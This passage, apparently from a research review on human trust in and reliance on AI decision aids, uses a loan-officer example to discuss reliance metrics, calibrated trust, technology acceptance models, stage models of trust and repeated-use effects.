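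Over-reliance is the share of cases in which the officer gave up a right answer for a wrong one, here 9 of 12, or 75%. Under-reliance is the share in which the officer kept a wrong answer despite correct advice, here 3 of 18, or about 17%. The officer did better with the system than alone, but would have done just as well by always accepting its answer.

The officer can also barely tell good advice from bad. The officer made 15 correct switches, while switching in a random 24 of the 30 disagreements would produce 14.4 on average. Neither the switch fraction of 24% nor the final agreement of 94% shows any of this.

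These percentages depend on which cases go into the denominator. An older approach, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* calls the traditional view, includes the cases in which the officer and the system agreed from the start. The system was wrong in 20 cases and the officer ended up with its answer in 17, so over-reliance becomes 85%. The system was right in 80 cases and the officer rejected its answer in 3, so under-reliance falls to about 4%. The percentages change even though the officer's decisions are the same, so two studies that both report "over-reliance" may not be comparable. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) lists several definitions of reliance, some based on the accuracy of decisions and others on how often people follow advice.

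### Calibrated trust

Lee and See introduced the idea of calibration, which is how closely a person's trust in a system matches what the system can do. A person who trusts a system more than its capabilities justify may over-rely on it, and a person who trusts it too little may reject good advice.

Checking for a match is harder than it sounds, because a questionnaire score of 5.4 out of 7 and an accuracy of 80% are on different scales. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, put both sides on a scale from 0 to 1 in a testbed built around a chatbot. They define the gap at each step as

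Δ = H − M

where H is the estimate of the person's trust and M the estimate of the system's trustworthiness. If the gap is larger than a set threshold, the person over-trusts the system. If it is negative and exceeds the threshold in size, they under-trust it. Anything in between counts as well calibrated. The thresholds were 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring.

In one legal session, H was 0.876 when an observer recorded a flaw in the system, which lowered M to 0.492. The resulting gap of 0.384 was well into over-trust, but the testbed had updated M before the participant saw the flawed response. One step later, H had fallen to 0.650 and the gap to 0.158.

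The estimates are rough. M depended on observers' judgements of events in the session, and it started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general knowledge benchmark. As a result, all 15 participants were classed as "under-trusting" before they had done anything. About 85% of H's weight came from whether participants accepted the chatbot's responses and 15% from their ratings, so H mostly measures reliance.

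In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object to this kind of overlap in the field as a whole. They argue that calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are distinct concepts, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow an AI's predictions. Suppose the officer in the loan example correctly believes that the system is right in 80% of such cases. The officer's trust is then calibrated, but the officer still over-relies on the system in 75% of the cases where it is wrong, because knowing its overall accuracy doesn't reveal which of its answers are wrong.

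Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, openly use reliance as a stand-in for trust because they see no definitive way to measure trust itself. They measure miscalibration as the reward a team loses compared with the best possible decisions. If each correct loan decision earns one point, the officer and the system fall 20 points short. Eight of those points come from cases in which both were wrong from the start, so the officer had no conflicting advice to weigh.

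All these calculations require someone to know the right answer. Benk and Sokol consider this requirement reasonable for well-defined problems but not for decisions whose goals are unclear. Even a well-defined question can be impossible to score. For example, a bank cannot observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.

### How well stated trust predicts reliance

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a review of the literature on automation, found that the correlation across people between how much trust they reported and how much advice they followed was on average "quite low". It therefore matters which of these researchers measure.

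Recent studies also mostly find a modest link between trust and reliance. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, trust correlated with following the AI's advice at 0.425, explaining about 18% of the variation. Participants who trusted the AI more also used the underlying evidence less. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same figures but calls the questionnaire a measure of "subjective reliance", so the same answers have been used to measure both concepts. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), where participants could change a decision after talking to an AI, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, and it did so weakly.

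How well trust predicts whether people follow advice can also depend on the type of advice. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* examined an alarm system that told participants either to let an item pass or to treat it as a threat. Participants' earlier trust correlated at 0.31 with accepting the all-clear but did not correlate with obeying the alarm.

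*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports much stronger correlations, between 0.80 and 0.95, between trust and switching to the AI's answer. It grouped decisions by the level of trust users had last reported and compared the groups. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so trust can predict a group's average behaviour well but any one person's behaviour poorly. Higher trust also went with more over-reliance and less under-reliance, as expected if trusting users accept more advice, both good and bad.

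Stated trust predicts stated intentions. In the first two studies by McGrath and colleagues, models that included trust scores explained at least 70% of the variation in whether people said they would follow the system. But agreeing that "I can trust the system" is close to agreeing that "I would follow the system's recommendation". McGrath and colleagues also acknowledge that people may not act on their intentions. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of AI financial advice, recommends measuring trust and reliance separately and, where possible, recording whether users accept, reject or verify the advice.

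Questionnaires and behavioural measures also tend to come from research on different kinds of AI. Survey researchers have focused more on chatbots and other conversational systems than on systems that make predictions or support decisions. Behavioural researchers have mostly used classification tasks with a fixed right answer, in which the participant accepts or rejects the AI's advice. Of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used novice participants and 7 used a simulated AI.

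Measures designed for yes-or-no recommendations are hard to apply to a chatbot, because its answer may be partly right and the user can question it further. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that a conversation could help people judge an adviser's competence by giving them more information, or could mislead them through rhetoric and appeals to authority.

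## Does trust itself lead people to adopt AI?

If trust leads people to adopt AI, a bank that wants its loan officers to use a new scoring system should start by winning their trust. Whether this works depends on the role trust plays. Trust may be a direct cause, so that officers who trust the system more use it more, whatever else they think of it. It may be a mediator, through which another cause acts. In that case, officers come to trust the system because they find it useful, and then use it because they trust it. Or it may be a moderator, which changes how strongly another cause acts. In that case, the system's usefulness leads officers to use it, but has little effect on those who do not trust it.

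### Trust in the technology acceptance model

Information systems researchers often explain adoption with the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989. In this model, people intend to use a technology if they believe it is useful for a task and easy to learn and operate. Ease of use also makes a technology seem more useful. The model is about voluntary use, so it applies less well to employees who are required to use a technology.

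Trust entered the technology acceptance model (TAM) through research on online shops. In *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping*, Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003) surveyed business students about the last website where they had bought a book or CD, and analysed 213 responses. Usefulness, ease of use and trust each predicted students' intention to use the site. The standardised coefficient was 0.40 for usefulness and 0.26 for trust. Students who trusted the shop more also tended to rate its website as more useful, which makes sense because customers benefit from the site only if the shop delivers what they order.

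These students were rating a company. Gefen and colleagues deliberately excluded trust in technology because, they argued, technology lacks integrity and benevolence. Their measure of intention is also very close to trust, since they asked whether students were willing to give the vendor their credit card details and other information. Mayer and colleagues would call that willingness trust, and would call the beliefs that predicted it perceived trustworthiness. Gefen and colleagues acknowledge this difference in terms. In the 1995 model, then, the 0.26 describes the link between perceived trustworthiness and trust, and does not show what trust leads people to do.

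The simplest equation for trust as a direct cause is

A = b0 + b1U + b2T

where A is adoption, U is perceived usefulness and T is trust. The coefficient b2 is the change in adoption that goes with one more unit of trust when usefulness stays the same.

The size of b2 depends heavily on which other variables are in the equation. When Gefen and colleagues used only trust and familiarity with the vendor to predict intention, the coefficient for trust was 0.52, twice as large as in the full model. Much of the apparent effect of trust therefore overlapped with the effects of other beliefs, such as perceived usefulness.

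### Which comes first, usefulness or trust?

If trust is a mediator, a second equation describes how usefulness builds it:

T = a0 + a1U

Usefulness then affects adoption both directly (b1) and indirectly through trust (a1 × b2). Gefen and colleagues assumed the reverse, that trust makes a site seem more useful.

Researchers have modelled trust in AI both as a result of finding it useful and as a cause. *User Intent to Use DeepSeek for Healthcare Purposes* (2025) proposed that people who find the chatbot useful come to trust it, and that this trust makes them intend to use it for health questions. *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026) placed trust before usefulness. Trust had no significant direct link with students' intention to use a chatbot, but it had a significant indirect one and was strongly related to how useful and easy to use they found it. The suggested explanation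 is that students who distrust a chatbot need more effort to use it and find its answers less helpful.

A single survey cannot settle whether trust or usefulness comes first. In the online shopping study, intention correlated at 0.72 with usefulness and 0.62 with trust, and usefulness and trust correlated at 0.57. Leaving ease of use aside, these correlations give standardised coefficients for predicting intention of 0.54 for usefulness (b1) and 0.31 for trust (b2), which fit either order.

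| Assumed order | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust → usefulness → intention | 0.31 (trust) | 0.57 × 0.54 = 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Usefulness → trust → intention | 0.54 (usefulness) | 0.57 × 0.31 = 0.18 | 0.72 |

Both versions reproduce all three correlations exactly, so the fit gives no reason to prefer one, but a bank would act on them differently. If trust comes first, reassuring officers about the vendor should make the scoring system seem more useful to them. If usefulness comes first, the bank would do better to show officers what the system can do for them.

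*The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 40 studies and fitted a set of linked equations to them, a method called meta-analytic structural equation modelling. Usefulness and expected performance affected acceptance indirectly, through trust and attitudes, which predicted the intention to use AI. This is the best support so far for trust as a mediator. However, it comes from the abstract of a conference poster, which gives no coefficients, so it is unclear how much of the effect passes through trust and how much through attitudes. Pooling also makes correlations more precise without showing which belief came first.

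### When usefulness matters more to people who trust

To test moderation, researchers add the product of usefulness and trust:

A = b0 + b1U + b2T + b3(U × T)

The effect of one more unit of usefulness is now b1 + b3T, so it varies with trust. Suppose all the variables are measured in standard deviations from their averages, with b1 = 0.3 and b3 = 0.2. For an officer whose trust is one standard deviation below average, the effect of usefulness is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. For an officer whose trust is one standard deviation above average, it is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, five times as large.

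With b0 = 0 and b2 = 0.2, the equation predicts these levels of adoption:

| | Usefulness one SD below average | Usefulness one SD above average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust one SD below average | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Trust one SD above average | −0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

In this example, the average effect of trust on adoption is 0.2, but trust has no effect among officers who see little use for the system and a larger than average effect among those who find it useful. A campaign to raise trust could therefore increase adoption considerably among officers who find the system useful. It would not increase adoption among the others unless the system also became more useful to them.

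The equation fits equally well whether trust changes the effect of usefulness or usefulness changes the effect of trust, so researchers have to decide on theoretical grounds which variable is the moderator.

### Forty years of research on trust at work

Organisational researchers faced the same choice between models before anyone applied them to AI. Dirks and Ferrin (2001), in *The Role of Trust in Organizational Settings*, reviewed 40 years of studies on the effects of trust between people at work. More than 90% of the studies tested for a main effect, a direct influence of trust on an outcome.

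The 43 studies of main effects gave much clearer results for attitudes than for behaviour. All 12 studies of satisfaction found that people with more trust were more satisfied, for example with their job or their supervisor. Trust also usually went with accepting decisions and goals. But only six of ten studies found a significant effect on whether people share more or better information with someone they trust. Results for group performance were also mixed. The most consistent behavioural evidence was for individual performance and voluntary help beyond a person's formal duties.

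Part of this contrast could come from the method, because many studies asked the same people about their trust and their attitudes at the same time. Someone in a good mood may answer both favourably. Dirks and Ferrin considered this problem but noted that two experiments on satisfaction found effects similar in size to those in the other studies, so the method probably does not explain the whole relationship.

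They explain this by arguing that trust gives people no motive to act. Goals, incentives and rules do that, and trust affects how people respond to them. An employee who trusts a colleague can put all their effort into a shared goal, while one who doubts the colleague will divert some of that effort into self-protection, even if they want the goal just as much. Here trust works through expectations about what the other person will do.

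Trust can also change how people interpret what someone has already done. In Dirks and Ferrin's example, an employee who trusts their manager is likely to accept and act on the manager's criticism, while one who doesn't is likely to dismiss it as inaccurate. Similarly, a loan officer might take an unexpectedly low score as a warning about the applicant if they trust the scoring system, or as a fault in the system if they don't. Prior trust can also affect how people interpret outright errors.

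The clearest test is an experiment on work groups. Dirks (1999), in *The effects of interpersonal trust on work group performance*, found no main effect of trust on performance. But as Dirks and Ferrin report, highly motivated groups worked towards group goals when trust was high and towards individual goals when it was low. Motivation improved group performance only when trust was high. In the equation above, with motivation in place of usefulness, b2 would be close to zero and b3 positive. A researcher who tested only for a direct effect would have concluded that trust did not matter.

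Trust can reverse the effect of a motive. In a negotiation study by Kimmel and colleagues (1980), which Dirks and Ferrin also review, high aspirations led negotiators to share a lot of information and cooperate when trust was high, but to share very little and compete hard when trust was low.

The evidence for moderation was promising but limited. Of the nine studies Dirks and Ferrin list, six supported it and three gave mixed results. A later meta-analysis, *Trust and Team Performance*, found a clearer direct relationship than their review had. Trust within teams was positively related to performance (ρ = 0.30), even after controlling for trust in the leader and the team's past performance. The strength of this relationship depended on how much team members relied on each other to do their tasks, so both models have some support.

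### Weak and strong situations

Dirks and Ferrin expected the models to hold in different circumstances. A situation is "strong" if rules, incentives or other cues push everyone towards the same behaviour, and "weak" if people get little guidance. In a weak situation, trust should have a direct effect because little else determines what people do. In an intermediate one, trust should moderate the effect of the cues. In a very strong situation, trust should make almost no difference.

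Their theory is about trust between people, but it is easy to extend to the loan officer. If a bank put scores on the screen and left officers free to ignore them, officers who trusted the scores would probably use them more. If the bank also paid a bonus for fast decisions, every officer would have a reason to use the scores, but those who trusted the scores would respond more to the bonus. If the bank required officers to follow the scores, they would behave the same whether they trusted the scores or not.

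Dirks and Ferrin therefore advise that managers can loosen the rules and let trust guide behaviour where it is high, and add structure where it is low so that low trust does less damage. So a bank could get officers to use a scoring system without persuading any of them to trust it.

The theory would explain why the main effects in the review were inconsistent, but Dirks and Ferrin could not test it because the published studies gave too little information to rate how strong each situation was. They note that laboratory experiments tend to create moderate or strong situations, which may be why many of the studies that found moderation but no main effect were experiments.

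### Evidence from AI adoption

Estimates of the direct link between trust and AI adoption vary widely. *What Needs Attention?* (2025), a study of software developers and generative AI, found a large effect of trust on intended use, with a path coefficient of 0.49. *The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education* (2026), a survey of 1,254 students, faculty and administrative staff, found a weaker link between trust and how intensively people reported using AI, with a coefficient of 0.106. The coefficients for usefulness (0.322) and people's competence with AI (0.268) were larger.

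The two surveys sampled different groups, and one measured intention while the other measured reported use. They also controlled for different variables, and the online shopping study shows how much that can change the coefficient for trust. So we can't conclude that trust matters nearly five times as much to developers as to people at universities.

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 effect sizes from experiments and quasi-experiments with about 119,000 participants. Each study compared people's acceptance of AI with their acceptance of a human doing the same task. On average, people accepted AI slightly less, by 0.15 standard deviations. Li and colleagues then examined which features of the AI, the task and the users were associated with higher or lower acceptance.

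| Feature of the AI or task | Difference in acceptance, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Participants saw the AI as more capable than people | +0.475 |
| AI carries out the task instead of advising | −0.335 |
| Task involves sensitive personal data | −0.228 |
| Task involves moral judgement | −0.204 |

Li and colleagues did not code trust as a feature, so their results cannot show whether it leads to acceptance. Their measure of acceptance includes favourable beliefs about an AI's capability and reliability, which other researchers would count as perceived trustworthiness. The result for capability may reflect the greater usefulness of more capable systems, greater trust in them, or both. Only 21 of the 287 effect sizes came from cases in which participants saw the AI as more capable, and those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

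The meta-analysis bears on whether attitudes are a good guide to behaviour. Li and colleagues found no significant difference between attitudinal and behavioural acceptance in a simple comparison, but after adjusting for the other features of the studies, they found that behavioural acceptance was 0.266 standard deviations lower. Their behavioural category includes decisions to use AI as well as actual first use, so it is broader than observed reliance.

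Two student dissertations directly tested whether trust moderates AI adoption at work, and their results were mostly null. *Trust as a moderator in the influence of AI technology readiness* (2024), an MBA mini-dissertation with 213 respondents, examined whether trust strengthened the link between people's readiness for AI and their use of it. Trust strengthened only one of the links tested, the one between motivators of readiness and the use of AI in specialised tasks. Because the study tested several links, chance is a plausible explanation for the one significant result.

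In a doctoral dissertation, *The Influence Battle*, Musau (2026) surveyed 297 employed adults in the United States. Employees who saw more risk in AI were less likely to intend to adopt it. Trust in their organisation neither directly raised their intention to adopt AI nor weakened the link between perceived risk and intention, whereas the opinions of people who mattered to them did both. However, Musau measured trust in the organisation and its leaders, and employees may trust their managers but doubt the AI those managers have bought.

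Null results are also weak evidence against moderation, because interactions are hard to detect. Musau's model explained 43.9% of the variation in intention. An ordinary regression that explains that much would need about 440 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction that accounts for 1% of the variation. An interaction of that size could easily have gone undetected in Musau's sample.

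### Perceived risk

The features associated with lower acceptance in the meta-analysis, such as sensitive data and AI that acts on its own, also give people more to lose. In the model of AI decision aids by Solberg, Kaarstad and colleagues (2022), perceived risk affects whether trust leads to reliance, as it does in the 1995 model.

*Trust in AI*, a summary from IFE, the Norwegian research institute behind the model, lists what can undermine trust: doubts about the system's reliability, difficulty seeing how it works, and users' limited ability to steer it towards the outcome they want. It also describes risks that can deter people from relying on the system. Using it might expose sensitive information or leave the organisation open to crime or sabotage. Employees may also fear losing their jobs, their skills or the tasks they find meaningful.

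Because of these personal risks, a bank may not be able to increase use simply by increasing trust. Evidence that the scoring system is accurate may reassure an officer who fears approving bad loans but alarm one who fears being replaced, because an accurate system is a better replacement. Both officers could come to think more highly of the system, but perhaps only the first would use it more.

Researchers also disagree about the causal role of risk. Gefen and colleagues note that in some studies trust encourages people to buy online by lowering the risk they perceive, which makes risk a mediator. In the 1995 model, perceived risk excludes beliefs about the trustee, so more trust does not reduce it but only makes people more willing to accept it. The distinction matters for the officer who fears redundancy, because believing that the score is accurate does not remove that risk.

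Some evidence suggests that risk reduces reliance on AI. In *Trusting Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a master's thesis, 192 participants read short scenarios and decided whether to rely on an AI decision aid. Some kinds of perceived risk were associated with less willingness to rely on it. The participants had nothing at stake, so the scenarios could not reproduce the fear of losing a job or being blamed for a bad loan.

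### Can surveys show that trust causes adoption?

According to *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), most technology acceptance studies measure trust at a single point in time. This makes it hard to rule out that use leads to trust. In the university survey, *The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education* found a coefficient of 0.106 when it predicted use from trust and 0.108 when it predicted trust from use, so the survey supports both explanations about equally.

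Most of these surveys also ask the same person to rate trust, usefulness and intention, so general enthusiasm for AI could raise all three ratings. Researchers could reduce this bias by asking about trust one month and measuring use from system records the next.

Another weakness in the evidence is its reliance on stated intentions. Musau cites studies in which people who intended to use AI were more likely to use it. But stated trust predicts stated intention much better than it predicts whether a person follows advice, so even where trust is strongly linked to intention, its link to observed behaviour may be considerably weaker.

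An experiment that changed only trust would give better evidence, but it is hard to design. Telling officers that a score is accurate may raise their trust, but it also makes the score seem more useful. If they then use it more, either change could be the reason. To separate the two, researchers would need one treatment that mainly affects trust and another that mainly affects how useful the score seems, and they would have to check that each treatment did so.

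Even a well-designed study could mislead if its participants had to use the system. A survey of loan officers who must use their bank's scoring system might find no link between trust and use, because everyone uses it. Their trust could still matter, since some might stop using the system if the bank made it optional. Trust could also affect work that the requirement does not cover, such as how carefully an officer checks the data on an application before accepting the score.

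## How does trust form and change with use?

A loan officer who starts using a new scoring system knows almost nothing about how it behaves, so any initial trust in it must come from something other than experience with it. After a thousand applications, the officer has a settled opinion. Researchers disagree about how trust changes in between. Some think it only rises or falls as a person learns more, while others think it becomes a different kind of trust.

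### Three stages of trust between people

Roy Lewicki and Barbara Bunker set out the best-known stage model in 1995 and 1996. Their *Developing and Maintaining Trust in Work Relationships* adopts a definition of trust as "confident positive expectations about another's motives" in risky situations. *Models of Interpersonal Trust* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) compares the model with its rivals.

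In the model, trust begins as calculus-based trust, in which each party compares what it would gain by keeping the relationship with what it would gain by cheating or leaving. A new supplier may deliver on time because it wants more orders and because news of a failure would spread. A customer who understands this can trust the supplier without knowing it well.

Some relationships then develop knowledge-based trust, in which the parties know each other well enough to predict what the other will do. They learn this through repeated contact, as they work together, talk, and watch each other respond to different circumstances. Lewicki and Bunker argue that predictability builds trust even when the behaviour is poor, as with a friend who promises to come at seven and always arrives at half past. This conflicts with the 1995 model, in which subordinates can predict that a manager will punish bad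 news and trust the manager less for it. The examples differ because people can easily plan around a late friend, while the subordinates can protect themselves only by hiding what they know.

A few relationships reach identification-based trust, in which the parties come to share goals and values, so each can act for the other without supervision. Besides knowing each other, the parties have to develop strong positive feelings and start to care about their joint results as well as their own.

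In many relationships, trust never develops beyond calculation, and Lewicki and colleagues give four reasons. The parties may not need anything more, as with a dry cleaner who does good work at a fair price. Rules may limit what either side can do, as they do for a stockbroker. The parties may already know enough to see that the relationship has no future, or one of them may have broken the other's trust.

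Mayer and colleagues describe trust as changing over time without passing through stages. It remains the same kind of trust, but it comes to depend less on beliefs about integrity and more on beliefs about benevolence. They add that strong organisational controls can hold this process back. If company rules require a manager to treat staff fairly, staff learn little about the manager from being treated fairly. Rousseau and colleagues also avoid a strict sequence. In their account, trust based on calculation and trust based on emotional attachment coexist, with attachment making up a larger share as the relationship goes on.

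### Trust between strangers

Lewicki and Bunker expected trust to start at zero or slightly above. Several researchers have found much higher trust between people who have just met. In a 1995 experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, participants often passed money to a stranger with no reason to expect any of it back. Kramer (1994) surveyed MBA students who had not known one another before and found high trust.

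McKnight, Cummings and Chervany (1998) argued that initial trust in a stranger comes from a person's general propensity to trust, from institutional safeguards such as contracts and regulations, and from quick judgements based on the stranger's category, such as fellow professional or member of a respected firm. Such trust can be high but fragile, because so little supports it.

*Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust*, a study of teams, goes further and argues that trust formed before people interact and trust built through interaction are different forms, produced by fundamentally different processes. If so, a team with high trust on the first day still has to build knowledge-based trust separately, through interaction.

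### Versions for technology

Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies of trust in automation and divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's tendency to trust automation, whatever the system or setting. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as how hard the task is and how busy the person is. Learned trust comes from experience and reputation. Part of it exists before the person first uses the system, and the rest changes during use.

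These are layers rather than stages, because all of them can be present at once. A loan officer may be wary of machines by nature, short of time this morning, and impressed by six months of sensible scores. A day-to-day change in the officer's trust could therefore come from workload rather than learning.

In 2018, Siau and Wang proposed that trust in AI has two phases. Initial trust depends on what people can find out before they commit to using a system, including what it looks like, the public image of AI, other users' reviews and whether they can try it first. Continuous trust depends on how the system performs in use, including its reliability, its protection of private data and whether its goals match the user's. Siau and Wang list some factors, such as the ability to explain a decision, under both phases. Their article gives no data showing where one phase ends and the other begins.

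Cabiddu, Moi and colleagues reviewed 72 articles, mostly from management research, in *Why do users trust algorithms?* (*European Management Journal*, 2022). They found six influences on trust: users' propensity to trust, the usual reasons for accepting technology (such as usefulness), the algorithm's human-like features, its system-like features, social influence and familiarity. They also distinguished initial trust from trust over time, and linked the shift between them to whether users see the algorithm as human-like or as a system. They noted that most earlier work had treated trust as the product of a single encounter.

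### A loan officer and a scoring system

At the calculus stage, the loan officer weighs the time the scoring system saves against the risk of approving loans that go bad. Calculus-based trust between people also relies on the trustee having something to lose. If the bank drops the scoring system, the loss falls on the vendor, so an officer who counts on that deterrent is partly trusting the vendor.

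After a few months the officer can often guess the score before it appears. This predictability fits, or nearly fits, Lewicki and Bunker's definition of knowledge-based trust. But the officer can predict a score without knowing whether it is right, and evidence of its accuracy arrives late or never.

An overnight update can also make the officer's knowledge out of date. A colleague who adopts a new approach will usually explain it or show signs of it, but a vendor can replace a model without changing the screen the officer sees. If the bank announces the update, the officer may return to the evidence available on the first day, such as the vendor's reputation and the bank's own tests. If it does not, the officer will go on trusting the system based on experience with the old model. Cabiddu and colleagues see a similar difficulty with algorithms that learn from new data, which they expect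 to become harder to predict over time. If so, more experience would not necessarily bring more knowledge.

Identification-based trust requires each party to take on the other's values, so it cannot fully develop between an officer and a scoring system. The officer can absorb the system's criteria and start to see a short employment history as a warning sign, but the system cannot absorb the officer's values. The nearest equivalent is the agreement between goals that Siau and Wang describe. The score's objective may suit an officer who wants to avoid defaults, but the vendor could change that objective in the next update.

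People can develop strong feelings for a machine that doesn't share their goals. Siau and Wang suggest that people may bond with a robot dog that recognises its owner and shows affection. If a lender gave its software a friendly manner, an officer might grow fond of it. The officer would then feel the emotional part of identification, even though the software had no commitment to the officer. The officer could more reasonably identify with colleagues who built or tested the system, since they can share the officer's aims.

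### From cues to beliefs

Stage models describe what trust is based on at different times, but they do not explain how a person gets from a system's actual qualities to a belief about them. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) proposed the trustworthiness assessment model to explain this.

They compare the process to filling in a list of requirements. The blank list is the trustor's individual standards. The trustor ticks the standards the system seems to meet, crosses out those it seems to fail, and leaves blank any they are unsure about. The result is the system's perceived trustworthiness. Its actual trustworthiness is the list as someone with perfect information would fill it in.

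Actual trustworthiness in this sense depends on the trustor as well as the system. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of a medical system that is 85% accurate. A novice who would do worse alone may rightly consider it good enough, while an expert may require 95%. A loan officer whose own judgement improves could therefore rightly come to trust an unchanged system less. A system can also perform differently for people with the same standards. A system for detecting skin cancer might be 95% accurate on light skin and 80% on dark skin, so a light-skinned patient and a dark-skinned patient who both require 90% should reach opposite conclusions.

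People cannot observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues such as a reported accuracy figure, an odd output or a company's logo. Their judgement is reliably accurate only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | Meaning | How it could fail for a loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The cue is a good sign of trustworthiness | The officer has only the vendor's famous name to go on |
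| Availability | The trustor can obtain the cue | The vendor keeps its training data secret |
| Detection | The trustor notices the cue | The test results are behind a link that the officer never opens |
| Use | The trustor interprets and weighs the cue correctly | The officer gives three remembered defaults more weight than a test on thousands of loans |

The last failure has some experimental support. Schlicker and colleagues cite studies in which a few personal experiences with a system seemed to influence lay people more than results from large-scale testing did. So experience does not always make trust more accurate, especially when a person has seen only a handful of cases.

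### How one person's judgement reaches others

People also judge a system by what others think of it. Schlicker and colleagues call information straight from the system a primary cue, and information from someone else's assessment a secondary cue. For example, a designer tests a system and publishes some results. A certification body uses these results, and perhaps its own tests, to award a label. A bank's managers see the label, buy the system and recommend it to staff. Loan officers then tell each other whether they like it, and their complaints may go back to the designer.

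Secondary cues save work, since few loan officers could evaluate the technical documents themselves. They can also mislead without anyone lying. Managers may call a system trustworthy because it cuts costs, and an officer may take this to mean that its decisions are easy to defend. If a designer reports only overall accuracy, the certification body cannot tell how many future defaulters the system misses. Some cues are deliberately false, like the data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

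If officers rely heavily on each other's opinions, their agreement may also be weak evidence, because ten officers who praise the system could all be repeating one colleague's view. Schlicker and colleagues' paper is conceptual, so it identifies how judgements can go wrong but does not measure how often they do.

Other research confirms that people rely on cues with little connection to quality. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 65 articles, found that characteristics of the person, the AI and the context all predicted trust. The predictors included reliability and anthropomorphism, the degree to which a system seems human. Any developer can make a system seem human, however well it works. The meta-analysis explains differences in how much people trust AI, but not how that trust changes with use.

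### Does propensity fade?

Propensity ought to matter less as the trustor learns about the particular trustee. A standard rule for learning from evidence, called Bayesian updating, shows how this could work. Suppose an officer begins as if they had already seen *m* cases in which the system was right *k* times. After *n* real cases in which it was right *s* times, the officer expects it to be right with probability

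*p* = (*k* + *s*) / (*m* + *n*)

Suppose two officers use a system that is right 90% of the time. The cautious officer starts out as if they had already seen it get six out of ten cases right, and the trusting officer as if they had seen it get eight out of ten right.

| Real cases with known outcomes | Cautious officer | Trusting officer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
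| 100 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

The rule describes a belief about ability, which is only one part of trust. It predicts that propensity to trust will strongly affect how much new users trust a system but have very little effect on experienced users, provided they find out whether the system was right.

*Trust in AI Revisited* (2026) surveyed 97 employees of a major Swiss bank. It repeated a study of students' trust in ChatGPT by Karg, Ritz and Asprion (2025), who had found that people with a higher propensity to trust also saw the AI as more trustworthy. The new survey largely confirmed the original results, except that perceived performance did not significantly predict trust among the bank employees.

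This would make sense if the employees rarely learned whether the AI's answers were correct. If the two officers in the table never learned any outcomes, they would stay in its first row however long they used the system. But a sample of 97 could miss a moderate effect of performance. The survey was also done only once, so it cannot show whether propensity had faded since the employees first used AI.

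### What happens with repeated use

Few experiments are designed to detect whether people behave differently after using an algorithm for some time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials in which people made decisions with or without help from an algorithm. Only 51 (18.6%) dealt with this possibility.

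Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring the change directly. Their immediate effect is the difference an algorithm makes to someone who sees its advice for the first time. Their habituation effect is the further difference made by having had its advice on every earlier decision as well. Added together, they give the global effect, which compares people who always have the advice with people who never do:

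global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose that loan officers without a scoring system make 74% of decisions correctly. Officers who get the system today make 80% correctly, and officers who have had it for six months make 77% correctly. The immediate effect is 6 percentage points, the habituation effect is −3 and the global effect is 3. A trial that compared only officers who always had the system with officers who never did would show a benefit of 3 points, but not that half of the initial gain had disappeared.

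The habituation effect concerns the quality of outcomes, so we can't tell from it how trust changed. Officers might do worse because they have stopped checking the scores, or because they have learned to ignore warnings after too many false alarms. Trust would probably have risen in the first case and fallen in the second. Researchers would have to measure trust and reliance along with outcomes to distinguish the two.

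Wang and Baiocchi recommend estimating these effects by giving some people the algorithm throughout, giving others no access, and starting or stopping access at different times for the rest. They have tested the design only in simulations, not yet with real users. They also assume that nobody updates the algorithm during the trial. If a vendor updated it halfway through, a change caused by the update could look like habituation.

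There is little evidence from real decisions. Imai and colleagues (2023) ran a field experiment with a judge who decided whether to release defendants before trial, sometimes with an algorithm's advice and sometimes without. They found no sign that earlier cases affected later ones, but said their test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

Studies of trust itself have found that it can rise or fall with use. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, measured trust repeatedly during simulated drives in an automated car and found that it could increase within a single session. Glikson and Woolley's review (2020), as summarised by Cabiddu and colleagues, found that trust in robots tended to start low and grow with experience, while trust in virtual agents such as chatbots, and in AI embedded in other software, tended to start high and fall when the system proved less intelligent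 than people had expected. Chatbots have improved a lot since 2020, so the drop may now be smaller for them.

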